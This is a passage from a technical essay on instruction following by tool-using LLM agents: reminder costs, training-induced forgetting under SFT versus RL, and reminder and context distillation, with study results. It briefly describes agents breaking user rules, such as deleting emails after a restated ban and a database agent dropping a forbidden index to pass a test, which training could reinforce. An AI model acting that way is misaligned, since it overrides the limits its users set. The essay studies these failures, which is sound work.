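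Many providers charge less for the start of the input if it hasn't changed since the last call. Bui puts the saving at about 88% for the unchanged part. The last column below applies that discount to every rereading of a reminder.

| Inserted text | New tokens | Tokens read if all copies stay | Cost in full-price tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50-token reminder, every tenth turn | 1,000 | 96,000 | 12,400 |
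| 50-token reminder, every turn | 10,000 | 1,005,000 | 129,400 |
| 3,000-token prompt, every tenth turn | 60,000 | 5,760,000 | 744,000 |
| 3,000-token prompt, every turn | 600,000 | 60,300,000 | 7,764,000 |

If ordinary work adds 1,000 tokens per turn, the agent reads about 20.5 million tokens over the run without any reminders. Before any discount, short reminders add 5% to that if they appear every turn and 0.5% if they appear every tenth turn. Repeating the full prompt every turn would almost quadruple the total, and the copies wouldn't fit into a 256K-token window.

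The program can also delete each copy after one turn. The reminders then add only the number of tokens in the "new tokens" column to what the agent reads, and the context never holds more than one extra copy. A 50-token rule pinned at the start adds the same 10,000 tokens as a reminder that the program replaces every turn, so token use is no reason to prefer pinning the rule at the start.

### Badly timed, conflicting and ignored reminders

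The extra tokens in short reminders therefore matter little, but bad timing can do more damage. Five reads in a row may mean that a coding agent is stuck, but the database agent might need to inspect ten tables before it can safely drop anything. A reminder to stop exploring would interrupt that inspection.

Reminders can also conflict with a rule. If the agent's to-do list includes dropping `payments.refund_date_idx`, a reminder about unfinished items would push the agent towards breaking the ban. The risk is greater if the reminder is sent in the user's role, because the model could take it as the user's permission. An operator therefore has to check reminders against the standing rules as well as the agent's progress.

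Stored rules can go out of date. As described, neither Wang and colleagues' list nor REA's instruction store has a step for removing an instruction that the user withdraws. Zhu and Yuan's experiment with outdated rule blocks suggests that models will often keep enforcing such an instruction.

Even a correct and timely reminder can fail, as in the 13 email sessions where the agent deleted messages after reading the restated rule. The program can enforce some rules itself. For example, if it can detect that a query would change the payments schema, it can refuse to run the query. OpenDev lets operators install such checks, and the model can't override them.

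Reminders are more useful for rules that a program can't check, such as "keep any index the accountants might need at the end of the month". But it is also hard to write code that detects when such a rule applies. The program can repeat the reminder on every turn or ask a second model whether the rule applies, though the second model adds another call and another source of mistakes.

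## Whether agent training erodes the ability to follow instructions

Reminders and pinned rules work only if the model tends to follow the instructions it reads. Training could weaken that tendency before a run begins, which would be weight-level forgetting. For example, a company that trains the database agent on thousands of cleanup tasks might get a model that finds unused indexes faster but follows system prompts less reliably, including the ban on the payments schema.

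Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described the effect in 1989 under the name "catastrophic interference". They taught a small neural network to add one to a number, then taught it to add two, and it lost the ability to add one. A network keeps all its skills in the same weights, so an update that helps with one task can damage another. Large language models seldom lose a skill that completely. Recent studies examine how much they lose, and whether supervised fine-tuning (SFT) or reinforcement learning (RL) does more damage.

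### SFT compared with reinforcement learning

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths, science questions or tool use, using reinforcement learning (RL) or supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with dozens of settings for each. They then tested its old skills on six benchmarks, including IFEval, which uses a program to check whether replies follow instructions about their form. When the two methods reached the same score on the new task, the RL models had kept nearly all of their old skills and the SFT models had lost a lot. SFT on science questions caused about the same loss in models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. The main comparison pools the old benchmarks, so it doesn't show how much of the loss was in instruction following.

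Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, trained Llama and Qwen models on one of three tasks: IFEval, the knowledge test MMLU, or Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. They measured the gain on that task and the average loss on the other two, a maths test and two safety tests. The SFT examples came from a larger Llama model. All figures are percentage points, and a negative loss is a small improvement:

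| Model | Trained on | SFT gain | SFT loss elsewhere | RL gain | RL loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |

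Separate scores for instruction following come from Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Preserves Prior Knowledge Better*. They trained two Qwen2.5 models on maths problems and tested them on IFEval before and after:

| Training | IFEval, 3B model (%) | IFEval, 7B model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 80.6 |
| SFT on bare answers | 64.0 | 57.2 |
| SFT on reasoning written by GPT-4o | 68.0 | 64.4 |
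| SFT on correct outputs of the RL-trained model | 72.7 | 80.0 |
| RL | 73.4 | 80.5 |

Maths training can therefore lower a model's instruction-following score by 16 to 23 points, or not at all, depending on where the training text comes from. The drop after SFT also varies between models. In Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026), *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, SFT on maths solutions from a larger model lowered IFEval scores by only 1.5 points for Qwen3-4B, 4.1 for Qwen2.5-32B and 4.6 for GLM4-9B.

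### A jigsaw puzzle and a change of format

In their main experiment, Zhang and colleagues used a task their models couldn't do at all before training. They cut a photograph into nine squares, shuffled them, and asked a Qwen model that reads images to list the squares in the right order as numbers in brackets. SFT on bare answers raised the 3-billion-parameter model's score from 0% to 53% in 200 steps, while RL took 27,360 steps to reach 66%.

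The SFT model's worst losses were on tests that ask where an object is in a picture, where the correct reply also contains numbers in brackets, the coordinates of a box. On one such test, the score fell from 88.8% to 6.1% after SFT, compared with 88.4% after RL. On a test of reading documents, SFT lowered the score by only 11 points. As the published example shows, the model now often wrote a plain list of numbers, as in the jigsaw task, instead of a JSON object with a box and a label. Format errors therefore account for some of the lost score. Hao and colleagues' SFT models had a similar problem and did badly when a prompt asked for an unfamiliar call format.

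Resemblance between formats doesn't fully explain these losses. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the same SFT lowered the score on the box test from 90.0% to 32.9% and the score on MMStar, a multiple-choice test about images, from 62.8% to 0.0%. Guessing would score well above zero, so the model had probably stopped answering in the required form on MMStar too. That would be a problem for an agent, because a new tool list or output format is itself an instruction. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect such damage. In a simplified classifier, training on entirely correct examples still causes forgetting if it also fits their style.

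### Why a model's own outputs do less damage

RL can reinforce only what the model already writes at least some of the time. Suppose the database agent writes a valid JSON call 60% of the time, a valid call in tags 20% of the time, and a broken call the remaining 20%. If the program accepts both valid forms, RL can make every call valid by removing the broken ones and keeping the others in proportion, which gives 75% JSON and 25% tags. The KL divergence from the original model is then ln(1/0.8) = 0.22. SFT on examples that all use tags also makes every call valid, but the divergence is ln(1/0.2) = 1.61. Shenfeld and colleagues proved, under simplifying assumptions, that RL with a right-or-wrong reward ends at the solution closest to the starting model among those that are always right.

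They also found that this divergence, measured on the new task, predicts how much a model forgets. It explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a toy network that classified images of digits and clothes, and 71% in the language models. In the toy network, they could work out which correct labels were closest to the original model's predictions, and SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than RL. Forgetting therefore depends on the text a model learns from, and the choice between SFT and RL makes little difference in itself.

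Chen and colleagues agree about the text, but in their experiments the divergence didn't always predict forgetting. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) also reports on two models that had drifted equally far by another measure, but one retained 83% of its old performance and the other 95%.

Training a model on text it wrote earlier can still cause forgetting. When Chen and colleagues had the starting model write all the examples once, SFT on the correct ones caused severe forgetting. When the model wrote new examples at the start of each pass through the data, it forgot little or nothing. Diao and colleagues attribute forgetting to tokens that contradict a confident prediction. When they left out the tokens that ranked in the lowest 15% for both the model's uncertainty and the token's probability, forgetting almost disappeared. But text the starting model wrote itself should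 contain few such tokens, so this explanation does not easily account for the severe forgetting that Chen and colleagues found. Perhaps more of these tokens appear as the model changes and its old examples stop resembling what it would now write.

### The two-peak picture

There is also a theoretical argument that RL should cause more forgetting than SFT, and Chen and colleagues tried to find out why the argument fails. The KL divergence between two models depends on which comes first. Let T be the probability that an ideal model, with the new skill and all the old ones, gives an output, and let M be the probability that the model in training gives the same output.

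forward KL = the sum over all outputs of T × ln(T / M)

reverse KL = the sum over all outputs of M × ln(M / T)

SFT minimises the forward version and RL with a KL penalty minimises the reverse one. Suppose there are three kinds of output, old skill, nonsense and new skill, and the ideal probabilities are 0.49, 0.02 and 0.49. A model that can form only one peak has to compromise:

| Model | Old skill | Nonsense | New skill | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
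|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread out | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| New skill only | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.96 | 1.24 | 0.58 |

Forward KL severely penalises a model for never producing something the ideal model produces, so it favours a spread-out model that keeps some of the old skill. Reverse KL penalises nonsense more and favours a model that has lost the old skill. Consistent with this argument, in a simulation with a single bell curve, the model lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old peak when it learned the new skill under forward KL, and 0.70 under reverse KL.

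A language model's distribution can have many peaks. Suppose one peak already covers the old skill and a second is in the wrong place, each with half the probability. At the old peak, M and T are both about 0.5, and ln(0.5/0.5) = 0, so reverse KL doesn't push that peak to move. At the misplaced peak, M is 0.5 and T is perhaps 0.01, which adds 0.5 × ln 50 = 1.96 to the penalty. This is almost the whole penalty, so training moves the misplaced peak to the new skill and leaves the old one where it is.

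SFT trains only on examples of the new skill. Even once the new peak is in the right place, its weight of 0.5 leaves a loss of ln(1/0.5) = 0.69 on those examples. Shifting weight from the old peak to bring the new one to 0.6 lowers the loss to 0.51, so training keeps weakening the old skill after the model has learned the new one. In the two-peak simulation, forward KL removed 0.12 of the overlap with the old peak, while reverse KL left it largely intact. A lower learning rate protected the old peak under forward KL, but then the model didn't learn the new skill.

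This picture is only an intuition, because RL minimises reverse KL to such an ideal model only if training includes a KL penalty. Yet in most of Chen and colleagues' tests, models trained with RL forgot no more without the penalty than with it, and Shenfeld and colleagues used no penalty.

### When reasoning training lowers compliance

*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) found that reinforcement learning (RL) can weaken instruction following, although the other evidence so far suggests that it is safe. The paper's benchmark, MathIF, attaches one to three checkable constraints to each of 420 maths problems, such as avoiding commas or answering in Chinese. Fu, Gu and colleagues trained four Qwen2.5 models to reason and measured the share of replies that obeyed every constraint. For the general 7-billion-parameter model, compliance fell from 16.0% to 7.9% after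 supervised fine-tuning and to 10.5% after RL alone, while its average maths score rose from 13.6% to 23.1% and 28.4%, respectively.

The drop after RL is convincing only for that model, which complied in 23 fewer replies. In the other three, compliance fell by two, four and eight replies out of 420, which could be chance. All four models followed few constraints even before RL. A reward of 0.1 for using the markers that enclose the reasoning brought the 7-billion-parameter model's compliance back to 14.5%, but lowered its maths score by 3.6 points.

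Some of the loss may come from longer replies rather than from the model losing the ability to follow instructions. Reasoning training can make replies longer, which puts more text between the constraint and the answer. Fu and colleagues continued RL on a small reasoning model with different limits on reply length. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, compliance rose from 17.1% to 19.0%, and with 8,000 it fell to 14.3%. Repeating the constraint at the end of the reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's compliance from 43.8% to 59.3%, although it then solved fewer problems (63.8% instead of 70.0%). Repetition can't restore a lost ability, so the model was already able to follow many of the constraints it had been breaking.

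Wei, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*, found that after RL on maths, Qwen3-8B-Base followed IFEval's instructions 6.5 points more often on average, but the share of prompts on which it succeeded at least once in 32 attempts fell by 9.8 points. A second model and a second benchmark showed the same pattern, with one training run per setting. Prompts that the model used to get right some of the time had become ones it always got right or always got wrong. The prompts it always got wrong are a problem for later RL, because the model learns nothing from a prompt on which every rollout fails.

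Both studies trained models on maths, and neither tested agents. *ReasonIF* (2025) found that even the best open reasoning model it tested followed instructions about the reasoning itself less than 25% of the time. It didn't compare the models with versions from before reasoning training, so the result doesn't show that the training caused the failures.

### Before and after agent training

The gap between SFT and RL looks similar for agents. *PivotRL* (2026), from NVIDIA, trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on customer service, software repair, terminal work and web browsing. SFT lowered the model's average score on tasks unrelated to agents, such as maths and science questions, by 9.5 points, while RL on single turns taken from the same examples raised it by 0.2.

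*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct figures for instruction following. The team trained a 106-billion-parameter model at Amazon in eight stages. They tested it after a stage of RL on instructions and again at the end, after three stages of agent training and a final stage that rewarded answers a judge preferred. Its score rose from 94.5% to 95.4% on IFEval and fell from 77.8% to 76.9% on IFBench, a harder test of the same kind. On Multi-challenge, which tests conversations of several turns, its score rose from 55.8% to 65.8%. Agent training evidently needn't erode instruction following, though the final stage could have repaired damage from the earlier ones.

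A narrower kind of erosion does show up after SFT, where models call renamed tools by their old names more often. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) renamed tools and measured how often models still used the old names. For three tools, the rates rose from 7.9%, 1.7% and 1.6% before training to 22.0%, 7.6% and 23.4% after 800 steps of SFT. An early RL checkpoint had rates of 8.4% and 0% for the first two. If a company renamed `run_sql`, an agent with this habit would make some calls under the old name, even with the new one in its context, and the parser would reject them.

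RL can also make an agent lose abilities. Bian, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-OPD*, saved 100 versions of a search agent during one RL run. The last version answered 2,808 validation questions correctly, but 4,553 had been answered correctly by at least three of the versions. They treat the difference as forgotten ability and use on-policy distillation to recover some of it. However, three out of 100 is a low threshold. If each version had an independent 5% chance of answering a question correctly, at least three would succeed 88% of the time, even if the agent had never learned the answer. The figures also measure correct answers, not whether the agent followed instructions.

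Whether training erodes instruction following depends in large part on whether the training score includes the rules. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) rewarded agents for following the rules, and the share of Qwen3-4B's rollouts with a violation fell from 37.3% to 10.2%. Its task performance also fell, from 48.6% to 38.0%. In 41 situations copied from the middle of runs, this agent made the forbidden call 19.5% of the time before training and never afterwards, and it made the permitted version of the call more often after training.

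### A test that would separate training from drift

An agent that breaks the payments ban on turn 40 may have become less obedient in general, or it may have become more prone to drift. To tell these apart, an engineer can measure compliance on the first turn and on a late turn, both before and after training. The percentages below are invented:

| Model | Turn 1 | Turn 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 95 | 85 |
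| After training, if it weakened obedience in general | 85 | 75 |
| After training, if it made drift worse | 95 | 65 |

The engineer should use the same tempting request on both turns and run the test in two ways. In the first, each model writes its own history, as it would in use. In the second, both models continue the same saved history, so that longer replies or earlier lapses by the trained model can't account for the difference on turn 40.

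No published study appears to have made all four measurements on an agent that uses tools. Chang and colleagues tested conversations before and after agent training but didn't report compliance by turn. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* compared the same mid-run situations before and after training but had no matching test on the first turn. Tests of drift, such as Zhu and Yuan's, follow finished models over many turns without comparing them to an earlier version. A developer who has kept a copy of the model from before agent training could run the missing experiment without any further training.

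## Distilling reminders and instructions into the model

Training can weaken or strengthen a model's tendency to follow instructions. Adding reminders during a run requires a program that decides when to add them, and the agent has to read them every time. Distillation moves this work into training. The developer shows the reminders to one copy of the model, the teacher, and trains another copy, the student, to act the same way without them.

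### Acting as if the prompt were there

The method grew out of context distillation, which trains a model to behave without a prompt as it does with one. *Learning by Distilling Context* (Snell, Klein and Zhong, 2022) developed this into a general technique. The teacher receives a task input with detailed instructions and writes an answer. The student starts with the same weights and is trained to give the teacher's answer from the task input alone. A student of the database agent would learn from many examples to avoid the tables in the payments schema, without ever reading the ban on using them.

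Snell and colleagues tested this on ten language tasks, scoring answers by how much of their wording matched a reference answer. The teacher scored 43.4 with instructions. The student scored 9.0 before training, because its input contained no instructions. After training it scored 34.7, closing three quarters of the gap while using 11.1 times fewer tokens. This gain shows that a model's weights can store a description of a task. Such a description is easier to learn from examples than a ban that matters once in forty turns.

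### Why the student writes and the teacher scores

In this version the student trains on text written by the teacher. When it later runs without the teacher, it has to continue from its own text, including mistakes the teacher would never have made. This mismatch is called exposure bias, and it also affects SFT on flawless tool calls.

RL avoids the mismatch because the model writes its own attempts, but the reward gives little information about where an attempt went wrong. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* gives the example of a student that learns that "21" is the wrong answer to a sum without learning which step was wrong. On-policy distillation avoids both problems because the student writes the text and the teacher gives its own probabilities for every token. An early paper on the method, *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023), tested it on school maths problems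 with a student and a teacher of the same size. Training on the student's own text worked better than training on fixed examples, and the student outperformed the teacher.

Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, applied this to prompts. The student answers a question without the prompt. The teacher then reads the prompt, the question and the student's answer, and computes how probable each possible next token would have been at every point. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. With a prompt written for medical multiple-choice questions, accuracy was as follows:

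| Model | No prompt (%) | With prompt (%) | Distilled, teacher writes (%) | Distilled, student writes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4 | 72.2 | 75.2 | 76.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 59.4 | 66.4 | 71.0 | 76.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46.4 | 52.6 | 58.5 | 62.3 |

With a second prompt, for recognising harmful statements, letting the student write raised the scores of two models and lowered the third's by 0.2 points. The distilled models also beat the original models with the prompt, so they must have learned something besides the prompt, probably from practising on questions of the same kind. The scores measure correct answers, and a model can answer correctly without obeying everything in its prompt.

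The teacher's weights have to stay fairly stable during training. In experiments by Ye and colleagues, a model trained with a fixed teacher solved 53.9% of box-pushing puzzles, compared with 18.8% when the teacher's weights changed along with the student's at every step.

### On-Policy Reminder Distillation

In October 2026, Luo, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *OPRD*, extended the method to coding agents that work for many turns. They had noticed that such agents often failed to act on information already in their context. Their method, On-Policy Reminder Distillation (OPRD), works like this:

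1. SFT on 8,000 successful coding runs teaches the model to read a codebase, use tools and edit files.
2. A second round of SFT, on 2,000 examples, teaches it to act on reminders. The resulting model becomes both teacher and student.
3. The student attempts coding tasks without any reminders, and a program tests the code it leaves behind.
4. If the code passes, training makes every token the student wrote in that rollout more probable.
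5. If the code fails, a program constructs reminders from the record of the rollout. The teacher reads the same rollout with the reminders added and computes its probabilities at each of the student's tokens. Training moves the student towards them.

The teacher receives the student's weights at four points during training and stays fixed in between. It doesn't generate a better rollout of its own.

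A failed rollout can have two kinds of reminder. The global reminder summarises the final test results, and the teacher sees it on every turn. In one example, it contains the test results (three passed, two failed), the names of the files the agent changed, and an instruction to reread the task. A local reminder concerns a single tool result that the agent ignored or misread. The teacher sees it only while scoring the next turn, because a note about a failed search, for example, would be a distraction twenty turns later. The program discards any reminder that would reveal the reference solution.

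For a failed rollout, the loss at each token is the reverse KL divergence:

loss = the sum over possible next tokens of S × ln(S / T)

S is the probability that the student assigns to a token without seeing the reminders, and T is the probability that the teacher assigns to it with them. To save computation, the sum covers only the 100 tokens that are most likely under either copy. The program averages the loss over the tokens that the student wrote in the rollout.

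### One token of a database query

Suppose the database agent has just listed the unused indexes and written `DROP INDEX`. The ban on the payments schema is still in its context, forty turns back. The teacher also sees a local reminder that the list includes an index the user has told the agent to leave alone. With invented probabilities, the next token might look like this:

| Next token | Student, no reminder | Teacher, with reminder |
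|---|---|---|
| `payments` | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| `reports` | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| Anything else | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The loss is 0.60 × ln(0.60/0.05) + 0.30 × ln(0.30/0.85) + 0.10 × ln(0.10/0.10) = 1.49 − 0.31 + 0 = 1.18. Training lowers it by moving the student's probability from `payments` to `reports`. If the student reaches 0.20 for `reports` and 0.70 for `payments`, the loss falls to 0.40.

Both copies might give the call's opening brace a probability of 0.99, so the loss there is close to zero and training barely changes that prediction. Ordinary RL would penalise the brace along with the rest of the failed rollout. Distillation could also correct a missing brace if a reminder about JSON made the teacher more likely to write it.

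If the reminder doesn't change the teacher's probabilities, they match the student's and the loss is zero, which is why the second round of SFT matters. When Luo and colleagues inserted a reminder after an error, the original 4-billion-parameter model corrected or avoided that error 45.8% of the time. The rate was 49.3% after SFT on the coding examples and 77.1% after further SFT on the reminder examples.

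Context distillation also differs from OPRD in that it removes the instruction from the student's input, so the student has to store the instruction in its weights. In this example, OPRD removes only the reminder, and the ban stays in the input. The student can therefore learn to use a rule in its context, which might carry over to a different ban on a different database.

### How much of the gain comes from distillation

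Luo and colleagues tested the trained models without reminders on three benchmarks of real software problems, SWE-bench Verified, Pro and Multilingual. The agent had up to 200 turns, and automatic tests decided whether it had solved the problem. The scores are averages over the three benchmarks:

| Training | 4B model (%) | 9B model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.6 | 44.4 |
| Coding SFT | 39.3 | 47.9 |
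| Coding SFT, reminder SFT | 41.6 | 50.5 |
| Coding SFT, OPRD | 44.3 | 53.3 |
| Coding SFT, reminder SFT, OPRD | 47.9 | 55.9 |

The smaller model gained 11.3 points in all. Coding SFT added 2.7, reminder SFT 2.3 and the distillation stage 6.3. For the larger model, the three stages added 3.5, 2.6 and 5.4 points. Without reminder SFT, the distillation stage still added 5.0 points to the smaller model, somewhat less than with it.

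Some of the 6.3-point gain may not come from reminders, because the distillation stage also trains the student on its own successful rollouts. Luo and colleagues varied the weights of the two parts, and when successes counted four times as much as reminders, the model still averaged 46.3%, 4.7 points above its score before this stage. They don't report a run that used only the successes, which would show how much the reminders add.

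The other comparisons all favoured the full method. Applying the reminder loss to successful rollouts as well lowered the average from 47.9% to 46.0%, and using forward KL instead of reverse KL lowered it to 46.7%. Changing the teacher at every step gave worse results than changing it four times. But each benchmark has only a few hundred tasks, so chance alone could produce differences of one or two points.

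Inserting reminders at run time raised the untrained 4-billion-parameter model only from 36.6% to 39.2%, about as much as coding SFT, but the model ignored more than half of them. After reminder SFT, run-time reminders added 4.9 points, bringing the model to about 46.5%. This is close to the 47.9% from distillation, but the run-time reminders included global ones, which need the test results of an earlier failed attempt. An agent in ordinary use wouldn't have those results.

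### What a solved task leaves unmeasured

The three benchmarks measure whether the code works, not whether the agent obeyed a user's ban or wrote valid tool calls. If the database agent passes a disk-space test by dropping the payments index, OPRD reinforces the forbidden query, just as RL would.

Luo and colleagues also counted the errors the model made while working on 200 coding tasks. The total fell from 446 in the original 4-billion-parameter model to 378 after coding SFT and 222 after the full training. They give no count between reminder SFT and distillation, so the drop from 378 to 222 cannot be divided between those two stages.

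Some of the counted errors resemble broken instructions, such as changes to parts of a program that the task gave no reason to touch. Others resemble format errors, such as a malformed search pattern or an edit command that matches several places in a file. None of the categories directly measures broken user rules or calls that the parser rejected. Fixed rules found the obvious tool failures, and GPT-5.4 labelled the rest. The four error categories were also the ones that the local reminders covered in training, so the drop is good evidence that the model learned what the reminders taught, but weaker evidence about other kinds of lapse.

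### When errors carry the student too far

On-policy distillation has a weakness in long runs because the student's mistakes stay in the history. After several mistakes, the situation may be unlike any the teacher handles well, so the teacher's probabilities may be poor training targets.

In *TCOD*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used ordinary on-policy distillation to train two small Qwen3 models in ALFWorld, a text-based world of household tasks. The KL divergence between student and teacher rose during training, and the success rate fell almost to zero. In other student-teacher pairs, the divergence grew from turn to turn within a run.

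Their remedy is a curriculum that starts with short runs. In the first version, the student may take only a few turns:

number of turns = 1 + (number of updates / 2, rounded down)

In the first version, the student practises one turn at first, six turns after ten updates, and the full thirty after 58. In the second, the teacher takes the opening turns of a run it has already completed successfully, and the student takes over near the end. The handover then moves earlier until the student does the whole run. For the database agent, the student would start by practising the query that lists the indexes in the first version, and the final `DROP INDEX` in the second.

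With a teacher that was already trained on ALFWorld and scored 85.7%, the better version raised a 3-billion-parameter student from 65.7% to 81.4% and a 7-billion-parameter student from 75.4% to 86.4%. A second experiment used a general-purpose teacher on three kinds of task. Qwen3-1.7B averaged 0.2% after ordinary distillation and 18–19% with the curriculum. Qwen3-4B hadn't collapsed under ordinary distillation, and its average rose from 27.6% to at most 29.5%.

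A later study, *State-OPD* (2026), didn't reproduce the benefit on the same three kinds of task with a different teacher. Qwen3-1.7B reached 18.9% and Qwen3-4B reached 26.1% with ordinary distillation, compared with 18.0% and 25.7% with the first version of the curriculum. The curriculum may therefore help mainly in runs that would otherwise collapse.

*State-OPD* suggests that the teacher's guidance also gets worse because the teacher reads the student's earlier reasoning. The paper tests this by replaying a student's actions up to some turn and letting the teacher finish the task, once with the student's reasoning in its context and once without. For runs begun by Qwen3-4B, removing the reasoning raised the teacher's success rate by 0.8 points when it took over early and by 20.3 points when it took over late. The actions and their results were identical, so only the reasoning text could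 have caused the difference.

In the same study, the KL divergence fell over the course of a run when the teacher's input included the student's reasoning, and rose when it didn't. A low value late in a run can therefore mean that the teacher's predictions have shifted toward the student's mistakes, which complicates the use of KL divergence as a warning sign. The proposed solution gives the teacher only the task, the actions and their results, while the student keeps its full history. Combined with extra samples at points where the student was uncertain, this raised Qwen3-4B's score from 26.1% to 31.7%, mostly through gains on household tasks. Each figure comes from a single training run.

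OPRD's teacher reads the student's history with the reminders added. A local reminder might counteract misleading text by pointing the teacher back to the last tool result, but Luo and colleagues don't report how the teacher's reliability changes over a run.

### A teacher that reads everything at once

Distillation has also reduced the drop in performance that Laban and colleagues found when users reveal a task in pieces. A model usually does better with all the details in one message, so it can act as its own teacher. The teacher gets the complete request, while the student gets a conversation in which the user gives the same details one at a time, between the student's own premature answers.

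Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Answers*, call this canonical-context distillation. The student writes the final answer after the conversation, and a frozen copy of the original model scores it while reading the complete request. They train only the final answer, because earlier in the conversation the teacher would know details that the user hadn't yet given. Qwen3-8B solved 90.2% of maths problems when it received them whole. In conversations, its accuracy depended on the remedy:

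| Remedy | Accuracy in conversations (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 65.9 |
| Prompt to wait until the request is complete | 67.0 |
| Prompt to start afresh before answering | 72.8 |
| SFT on the same conversations | 65.9 |
| RL with GRPO | 74.8 |
| Canonical-context distillation | 82.5 |

A larger 14-billion-parameter teacher raised accuracy only to 69.9%, so the student seems to learn best from probabilities close to its own. Training on maths also raised the average on other tasks from 36.9% to 49.8%. SFT on the same conversations raised that average to 46.1%, so most of the gain doesn't depend on distillation.

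Errors in the conversation history misled the trained model much less than the original. When Lin and colleagues inserted a wrong solution as an earlier reply from the model, the original's accuracy fell from 90.2% to 33.0%, while the trained model scored 89.3%. With a wrong hint from the user, the original scored 63.1% and the trained model 88.3%. Ignoring the hint was right in this test, but the test doesn't show whether the trained model would give enough weight to a user's valid corrections.

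*Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) also trains how the model behaves before the request is complete. SFT first teaches it to wait or ask for missing details. This makes it too hesitant, so a second stage uses distillation to make it behave in conversation as it does when given the complete request. In this stage, the student writes the intermediate replies, but the teacher writes the final answer. In conversation, five trained models with 3 to 14 billion parameters reached 92–100% of the maths scores that the original models achieved when given all the details at once. The conversations also used up to 33% fewer tokens.

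Both methods help a model use details that arrive late, but the same setup could be adapted to address behavioural drift. The payments ban would appear right beside the latest request in the teacher's context and forty turns earlier in the student's. Neither study tested this.

### When the rules change

A rule trained into the weights applies to every customer who uses the model and stays until someone trains the model again, whereas an operator can delete a line from a prompt in seconds. If one company bans changes to its payments schema and another uses the agent to clean up its own payments tables, the ban belongs in the first company's prompt.

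Retraining can replace a distilled rule, but how well it works depends on the training data. Snell and colleagues taught a model to perform one of four tasks depending on a number in its input, then shuffled which number went with which task and distilled again. When each task appeared only with its own kind of text, the model partly relied on the text instead of the number to choose the task. Given the wrong number, it still did the task that suited the text 61% of the time. When they mixed the kinds of text across tasks, this fell to 16%, and accuracy with the right number was 70%.

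Keeping a rule in the prompt after distilling it into the model can reduce accuracy. In *When Context Returns*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) distilled prompts into models and then added the prompts back, which lowered accuracy in 8 of 14 combinations of model and task. Before distillation, a medical prompt had raised Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy from 60.0% to 73.2%. After distillation, the model scored 74.8% without the prompt and 65.3% with it, and 15.7% of the answers it got right without the prompt became wrong when the prompt was added.

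The highest such rate, 41.2% in a game about crossing a frozen lake, could be due to chance. The model played each game once with the prompt and once without, and unlike in the medical test, it chose its moves partly at random. It won 52.6% of games with the prompt, so if the two results were independent, about 47% of its wins without the prompt would have been losses with it.

Ordinary distillation trains the student only without the prompt, so it doesn't control how the student behaves when the prompt is added back. Wang and colleagues added a penalty for giving different answers with and without the prompt. In the medical example, accuracy was then 74.7% without the prompt and 75.3% with it. But in one game where the prompt still helped after distillation, the penalty lowered the success rate with the prompt from 86.5% to 70.1%. The penalty trains a model to respond less to a particular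 text, which could be a problem if the operator later edits that text and expects the model's behavior to change.

OPRD carries less of this risk when a reminder points to something the student can already read. But some of its reminders contain general advice. One type is an instruction to fix the main program before editing any tests. A team that writes its tests first wants the opposite order. It could switch off that type of reminder if reminders were added at run time, but after distillation it has to override behavior the model learned in training.

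Developers can instead leave the rules in the context and train the model to respond to them. Training on only 2,000 examples of this kind raised reminder-following from 49.3% to 77.1%. Each reminder came right after the error it concerned, so the test doesn't show whether the same training would make an agent obey a rule it had read a hundred turns earlier.
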